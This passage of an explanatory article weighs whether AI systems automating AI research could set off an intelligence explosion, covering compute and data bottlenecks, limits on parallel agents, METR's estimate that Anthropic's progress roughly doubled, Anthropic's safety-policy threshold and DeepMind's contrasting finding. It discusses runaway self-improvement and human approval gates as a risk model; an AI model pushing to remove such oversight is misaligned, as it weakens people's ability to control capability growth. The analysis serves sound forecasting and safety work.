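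In practice, very few organisations can afford to test an idea at the largest scale, because that takes a training run as big as those of the leading companies. The companies also hold data that outsiders lack. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, economists could estimate r without counting papers, and track how it changes as AI takes over more of the work.

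## What could slow or stop the process?

Besides researchers, automated research needs chips for experiments, data to learn from and time for each step to finish. A shortage of any of these could hold progress back even if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues list limits on all three among the frictions that an explosion would have to overcome, along with tasks that are hard to automate and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

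### Compute for experiments

If a company automates its research without adding chips, it gains researchers but no extra capacity to test their ideas. The new researchers might make up for this by designing experiments more carefully, dropping hopeless ideas early and learning more from small tests. But they might instead spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A delivery company needs one driver for each van even if drivers' pay rises by 10%, so the elasticity is 0. If a laundry uses 20% more machines per worker when pay rises by 10% relative to the price of machines, the elasticity is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements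 if it is below 1.

The elasticity matters a lot when one input grows and the other doesn't. The table shows how much total research effort rises when a company adds researchers but no compute, if compute starts at two-thirds of its research spending.

| Elasticity | 1,000 times as many researchers | A million times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times the effort | 1.5 times the effort |
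| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | about 126 times | about 112,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would raise research effort by only half. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion.

One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the spending choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the elasticity were 1, the companies would have kept splitting their spending between compute and researchers in the same proportions. Instead, the share going to compute rose, which gives an elasticity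 of 2.58. On this estimate, researchers can replace compute fairly easily, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version of the model in which researchers need near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as the training runs of the leading models. Those runs have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than pay, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. If it is zero, researchers can't substitute for experiments, so adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. Better algorithms don't help either, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor.

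The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. They consist of only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found instead that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. The error would cancel out if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it is in effect calculated as if the number of frontier experiments never changed.

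The more optimistic estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893. They call the results of their checks "qualitatively similar", but this one is below the threshold. Even at an elasticity of 0.893, research effort could still rise about thirtyfold before the shortage of compute stopped it rising further.

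The best reply to the compute objection is that experiments don't have to be large. If researchers can predict frontier results from tests a thousandth of the size, a company with enough compute for one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones. Researchers already make some such predictions from very small models. But a fixed reduction in experiment size only postpones the compute shortage. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Small experiments can also understate the value of a new method, as with the transformer, whose advantage was much smaller in small models than in large ones.

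### Data and feedback

A model that trains only on its own output eventually has nothing new to learn. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, reports an argument by Zenil that such training can't bring unlimited improvement without a continuing signal from outside. (The alternative is for the system to build explicit symbolic models, an ability the survey treats as missing from current systems.)

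In mathematics and programming, feedback from outside the model is easy to get, because a computer can check a thousand attempts at a proof or a program and keep the few that work as new training data.

Biology has few checks of this kind. To find out whether a molecule shrinks tumours, someone has to make it and test it on cells, then animals, and eventually patients. This can take years, and a single result may be misleading because patients differ from one another. Human experts can't always make up for the lack of checks by demonstrating good work for a model to copy. Chan and colleagues expect people to struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that already outperform them.

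An intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like biology. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is closer to mathematics. He points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers can measure exactly how well a model predicts unseen text. They can also measure how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

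A critic replied that defining such measures is most of the work. A system trained hard to raise a score often raises it without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure. Patel answers that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be very good at writing text and generating images. This is a good reason to think that progress in AI research is measurable. But measuring it takes more compute than checking a proof, because testing a new training method means training a model with it, so the shortage of compute is still a constraint.

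Patel also questions whether data are a separate bottleneck. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The public collections improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial text. AI systems could presumably do this work too. But the comparison covers only one stage of training, and filtering can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

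AI research might therefore accelerate while scarce data holds back other abilities. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects better AI researchers to close such gaps by inventing systems that learn more like people do. If they don't, AI could far surpass any human programmer and still have to wait for the results of clinical trials.

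### Long training runs

A large training run can take three months or more. Adding chips can shorten it only up to a point, because each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Until the run ends, the company's automated researchers can't benefit from the model it will produce.

Developers can still improve a finished model with further rounds of post-training or better tools, without repeating the long first stage of training. Chan and colleagues think repeated improvements of this kind might keep progress going between big training runs, though they say it is unclear how far the approach can go.

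Training can also become more efficient. In Chan and colleagues' example of a tenfold speed-up, software becomes about 500 times better. If all of that gain went into faster training, a run that now takes 90 days would take a little over four hours. That would only reproduce today's model, so a company would want to use some of the gain to train a stronger one. If it split the gain evenly between speed and model strength, it could train a model with 22 times as much effective compute in about four days.

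Competition might prevent companies from using the gain to shorten training runs. When training gets cheaper, a company can instead keep its runs at three months and build the strongest model possible. But it has a good reason to shorten them if that would put it ahead. Even a fixed three-month wait between generations would delay the example's speed-up by less than a year, so this is one of the weaker objections to an explosion.

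### Tasks that stay human

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to any research task that AI can't do. If people still have to do 5% of the work, such as deciding which line of research to pursue, that part takes as long as before. Research can then become at most 20 times as fast, however good AI gets at the rest.

The table gives the overall speed-up for different amounts of remaining human work.

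| Human share of the original time | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people still do a tenth of the work and AI is already much faster than they are at the rest, making AI ten times faster doesn't double the speed of research. Automating some of the remaining work helps much more. The economist Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

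The main reply is that the human share can keep falling. If it halved every six months, the maximum speed would double every six months. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. An explosion is therefore possible in principle, but nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate. GPT-6 currently fails at some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

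People may also choose to keep some tasks for humans. A company could insist that people approve each new model before it joins the research, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. If an approval takes two weeks, a more capable model won't shorten it. This kind of bottleneck might be the easiest to predict, though competition would pressure companies to remove it.

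### How much can a million researchers do at once?

Building a second, identical factory doubles output, but hiring a second research team to repeat the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a second copy of a discovery has no value. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models give too little weight to this difference.

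These models allow for some wasted effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, sets λ at 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 68% faster. But the fiftieth doubling speeds up progress by the same percentage as the first, so a million times as many researchers would make progress more than 30,000 times as fast.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks there is a limit at any given time to how fast productivity can rise, however many people work on it. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds, with each round depending on the results of the one before. Better tools could shorten the process. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line could let the engineers test many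 changes at once.

Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. Suppose a company can run two million AI researchers but can coordinate only 50,000 of them usefully. Adding another million achieves nothing until the company raises the limit of 50,000. What happens next depends on how quickly the limit rises:

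- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Even unlimited chips would not let researchers avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) versions. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try next, and they need earlier results to choose well.

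Because copies of an AI researcher start with the same knowledge, they should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell expects this to produce a large jump in how many can work together, but a jump isn't the same as having no limit. Copies also share the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. (He adds that developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.)

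The little evidence there is comes from much smaller groups. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory with three working at the same time, with each laboratory producing 40 papers. The three reached given levels of accuracy sooner, but they duplicated some of one another's work and cost about $280 in total instead of $92. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) studied two mathematical models in which knowledge also advances with diminishing returns as a community grows. In these models, researchers in larger communities should spend more of their time absorbing others' findings and less producing new results.

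Neither work establishes where the limit is for a million AI researchers. Trammell proposes measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and comparing what each group achieves in a fixed time. Until someone does this, his argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply multiply progress by the number of researchers. It doesn't justify expecting no explosion, and Trammell himself thinks that automated research will probably still produce one. Progress can also come from each copy becoming a better researcher, not just from adding copies.

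The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about large groups of agents. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly help to solve problems sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He extrapolates from existing experiments to a billion agents and gets far smaller gains than models of an intelligence explosion assume.

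A billion is far beyond anything in the data, but one case makes it harder to believe that groups of agents are useful only for easy problems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, took 88 hours and reportedly used a large group of agents. The case doesn't show how much the size of the group mattered, since a few agents given more time might have found the same proof.

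### Is the feedback loop too weak?

Naam's doubts about groups of agents are part of a broader argument in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects progress to be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

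Part of his evidence is that more AI activity has produced surprisingly little extra research. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

This comparison is at least as good evidence for a compute bottleneck as for the weakness of AI researchers, because experiments need chips. If the compute available to each researcher hardly grew, even very good AI could not have increased the number of experiments much, though it might have helped people choose better ones.

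Naam (2026) also argues, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI is much worse at real research than test scores imply. Naam compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on public tests. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap for OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. This is strong evidence against forecasts that turn test scores directly into dates for automated research. It is weaker evidence against an explosion, because it mostly concerns when AI will be able to do the research, and the loop reaches full strength only after that.

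He adds that companies have needed ever more resources to keep up the same pace, and that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with helping to *maintain* its progress. If that is right, AI is already offsetting some of the growing difficulty, so the feedback exists even if it has not been strong enough to accelerate progress.

Critics have disputed the claim that there is no acceleration. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) contrasts Naam's argument with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found faster progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, but much of the evidence behind that guess is confidential, so outsiders can't easily check it.

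Patel replies, in a passage Smith also quotes, that a weak ability can quickly become a strong one. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Someone who measured AI's contribution to mathematics in 2023 would have found almost nothing and learned little about what it would be in 2026. Patel expects AI research to follow the same path, since it too rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. But unlike a proof, an idea in machine learning may need a data centre to test it, so AI could become as good at machine learning as at mathematics and still make slower progress there.

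Naam's calculation is best read as an estimate of the loop's present strength. He is right that full automation would not abolish diminishing returns. But it would remove the delays that come from waiting for people, and a loop that is five times too weak while people do much of the work could be much stronger with full automation. In a research note for METR, two economists who also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discuss many of the same obstacles. They don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles "overwhelming", and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop, and Naam's estimate also depends on it. Naam says that he could be wrong, as many AI forecasters have been, and that he will update his figures as better data appear.

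### Which limits would prevent an explosion?

A bottleneck can prevent lasting acceleration only if it doesn't ease as AI improves. Compute for experiments is the bottleneck most likely to prevent it. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, and AI researchers can't learn to replace them with smaller ones, a company with a fixed stock of chips gets at most a brief speed-up. After that, it can progress only as fast as factories supply more chips. Trammell's limit on parallel work could also prevent lasting acceleration, but only if the tools for coordinating researchers improve more slowly than he expects.

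Tasks that people still have to do would cap the speed of progress, but a high enough cap would still allow an explosion. If people always had to do 5% of the work, research could become 20 times as fast. That would fit five years of progress into three months, provided the extra research brought as much progress as research does now, and would count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. A cap of 1.5 times, as in the first row of the compute table, would be far too low.

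Training runs would mostly delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can shorten them as software improves. A shortage of data would probably make progress uneven, with the fastest gains in fields where computers can check the answers. It would prevent an explosion only if computers turned out to be unable to check the answers in AI research.

The tightest of these limits largely sets the pace, so it would be a mistake to apply a separate discount for each one and multiply them together. If chips allow only a thousand experiments a month, it makes little difference whether a company can coordinate 50,000 researchers or two million, since most would be waiting in either case. When the company overcomes the tightest limit, the next tightest sets the pace. An early burst of progress could therefore end suddenly, even if the first bottleneck proves easy to remove.

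## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI can speed up AI research in three senses: AI systems can do more of the work, researchers can get more done in a day, and the models can improve faster. People often quote a figure for one as if it measured another. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code still needs people to decide what to try and chips to try it on, so a huge rise in the work AI does may make the models improve only slightly faster. An intelligence explosion depends on how fast the models improve, which is also the hardest of the three to measure from outside the company.

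### How much of the work does AI do?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each produce about eight times as much code as they did a few years ago, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic puts into use. Claude can also carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. But Anthropic says Claude is much weaker at choosing goals, and calls this the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

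OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

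An agent can run all day and produce nothing, so its running time doesn't measure useful work. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI calls its current system a "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

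There are signs that the agents help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Each researcher also ran more experiments in August than in any month since records began in January 2025, but the company had far more compute by then, so AI can't explain all of the increase.

Another episode suggests that chips are still scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models and used about 85% of the freed compute there, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its figures on code and experiments.

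### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has calculated how much extra research Anthropic's eightfold rise in code might represent. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In his simplest model,

researcher uplift = (rise in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

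An uplift of 2.8 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is much lower than eight because extra code is worth less and less if the thinking, reading and discussion that go with it don't increase.

Research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is multiplied by the uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

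The eightfold figure may be too high, because AI tends to use more lines of code for the same job. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa considers a case in which AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as necessary and AI helps most with the least important code. The last column of the table shows a harsher case, in which the code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of what remains after adjusting for that is worthless.

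| | All code counts equally | Long-winded code, mostly on minor tasks | Long-winded code, half of it worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 times | 4.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Speed of research | 1.8 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

The result depends little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The uplift is 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 2.91 if it is a good one. In the first case, researchers will spend less time on code, and AI must make coding about 23 times as fast for output to rise eightfold. In the second, they will spend most of their time on it, and AI need only make coding about five times as fast for the same rise.

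This result assumes that people divide their time sensibly. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would never more than double their code, because any more would be useless. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that there is no such bottleneck. It could equally mean that people write a lot of code that isn't worth having, now that it takes so little effort. The count also includes everyone who contributed code in the past year, whether or not they do research.

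Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though he notes that some colleagues at METR disagree. The uplift would be higher if AI also helped with other tasks. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### Can researchers tell how much faster they are?

Researchers' own estimates are much larger. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output. By October, they were reporting about a twelvefold increase in informal polls, where they voted with emoji reactions.

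Experimental evidence gives good reason to distrust these answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced software developers worked on some tasks with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but according to METR (2026), their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

AI has improved a lot since then, and METR thinks developers probably do work faster with it now. But a later version of the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much faster. Developers had become so reluctant to work without AI that it was hard to recruit a representative group, and some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

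Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold productivity gain would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have all its technical staff work four times as fast. The speedup would have to apply to everything they do, including meetings, with no loss of quality. The post describes this as very unlikely. People may overestimate their gain because they vividly remember finishing a small program in a tenth of the usual time and forget that the program was a small part of the week's work.

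### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Test scores are a more direct measure of whether the models are improving faster. The best evidence of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

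METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR had access to scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had been about 1.7 without the newest internal models. The unreleased models also make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and then returned to its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

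The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

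METR also considered evidence other than the index. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the models were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. In late 2025, factors other than AI probably played a large part, and one researcher at Anthropic named hiring as the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic was moving at 2.0 times its old pace, it would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. If Anthropic was really moving at 1.4 times its old pace, AI added only about 0.3 times the old pace.

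One researcher said AI lets people try far more experiments, many of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life".

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is believable because a good measure of what is working would be useful to a rival. But without that evidence, others can't reproduce METR's guess of 80% and have to rely on METR's judgment as a careful observer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasises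 that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but this is also hard for outsiders to assess.

The public data support some acceleration at Anthropic, and twice the old pace is a reasonable central estimate. That is far short of an intelligence explosion, which, as Chan and colleagues define it, would fit several years of progress into a few months.

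### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
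2. Finding better software takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of this, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace grows. After several months, it might be about ten times.

On Kwa's figures, by contrast, an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of research. The results differ mostly because his calculation leaves out the first and third steps.

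Cotra notes that the result of ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. The match is weak support, because the staff figure comes from an emoji poll and the result of ten comes from a chain of rough assumptions. If METR's true figure were 1.4 instead of 2, the chain would give a much smaller uplift. The third step of the argument is more useful, because it explains why AI has to help more each year just to maintain a faster pace.

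### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for progress "dramatically" accelerated by AI. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects model progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged itself to be well below this level. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that, although Mythos Preview was a large advance, it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to "human research, not AI assistance". In its April report on the model, Anthropic said AI's effect was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its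 conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

Anthropic said in an August report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below a twofold speedup. The company said there that it might plausibly have exceeded twofold, but that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the private indicators.

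Describing the result as "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading, even if literally true, because measurements in this field can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

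Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

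### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

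Google DeepMind and Anthropic both report that AI writes most of their code, but only Anthropic reports that its models are improving faster. This contrast illustrates why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research progress. Google DeepMind may use AI less effectively, or have less to gain from it because other things limit its research. Their indexes may also differ, and no outside evaluator has compared them.

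A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark and the October finding could both be true. AI could be making a large contribution that only offsets the rising difficulty of research, leaving the overall pace unchanged, or its contribution could have grown since the company took its measurements. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October result deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes newer figures.

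### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known public measure of AI's ability to do long tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), for which it timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as tasks get longer.

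A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours. One still couldn't safely hand it a day's work, because it would fail at half the tasks of that length. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written after the release of Mythos Preview, estimated by eye that the 80% horizon had doubled about every six and a half months over the whole record, but every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every six and a half months multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight.

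In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that the longest tasks would take people so long to complete that METR has to estimate the time.

A more serious problem is that a computer can check the answers to most of the tasks. Developers can train models most easily on such tasks, so progress on them may be faster than on the rest of a researcher's job. METR tested this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

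Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, and it resembles the work that Anthropic and OpenAI say people still do, such as deciding what to try and which results to believe. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI can carry out more and more of the research that people specify, but poor evidence about when it could direct that research. Naam's comparison with the companies' internal data suggests that time horizons overstate even how much specified research AI can carry out.

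### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Some of the disagreement over these findings is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a note for METR, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain that some people use the term as soon as AI helps to improve AI at all, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for AI that needs no people. Recursive self-improvement is well under way at all three companies by the loosest definition, but none has achieved it by the strictest.

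Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress shows "self-sustaining acceleration". They mean that each gain in capability makes enough extra research possible to produce a proportionally larger gain in the next round. Progress would then keep getting faster even if the company added staff and chips no faster than before.

In an open-ended loop of self-improvement, an AI system would find new problems, obtain fresh evidence about what works and train a successor that does all this better. Many systems that people call self-improving don't come close to this. A model that criticises and rewrites its own answer usually runs out of useful corrections after a few rounds. An agent that edits its own instructions can go further, but its weights stay the same, and people have chosen the goal and the test. Such self-refinement is limited because it relies on a fixed model and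 a fixed source of feedback. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly argues that continuing signals from outside are needed.

The leading companies are somewhere in between. AI helps build new models, which then help build the next ones, so the loop does include training a successor. But people still choose the research direction, check the results and step in when agents get stuck.

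METR's assessment does not show that this partly human loop sustains its own acceleration. A company that doubles its pace has accelerated once. To sustain the acceleration, it would have to reach three and then four times its original pace without AI needing a matching boost from elsewhere. METR compared the rates before and after one date, and a year of scores is too short to show whether the newer trend is itself accelerating.

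Even sustaining the doubled pace would be hard. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that total research input grew about 2.9-fold a year, if staff and compute matter equally. In the feedback equation, keeping progress at twice the rate requires input to double twice as often, which means growing about 8.5-fold a year. If hiring and chips kept growing as before, AI would have to make up the difference by making researchers' labour about 8.5 times as effective each year.

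These are OpenAI's growth rates from a few years ago, so the result is only a rough guide to what Anthropic would need. But it shows why data from the next two years will be much more informative than data from the past year. If AI gives researchers a large boost that then levels off, the faster pace should fade. If the pace holds or rises while staff and compute grow as before, the feedback must be very strong.

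Forecasts currently vary widely. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, while Naam thinks the loop is still five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. The published estimates of r, which are close to 1 after the main corrections, don't rule out either view. In their note, the two economists call their numerical estimates "very loose". Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress would help narrow them, but those are among the figures it removed from METR's report.

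## Would machine superintelligence make the economy grow rapidly?

If AI progress kept accelerating until a company had a superintelligent system, the world economy would still depend on factories, power stations and people. Whether output would then grow rapidly is a separate question, which economists study with models of production. Some use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30% a year. Others mean growth whose rate keeps rising, as on a hyperbolic curve, however slowly it starts.

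### Why a shortage of workers limits growth

A standard equation for an economy's output is

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match how income is divided, with a third going to the owners of capital and two-thirds to workers. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines.

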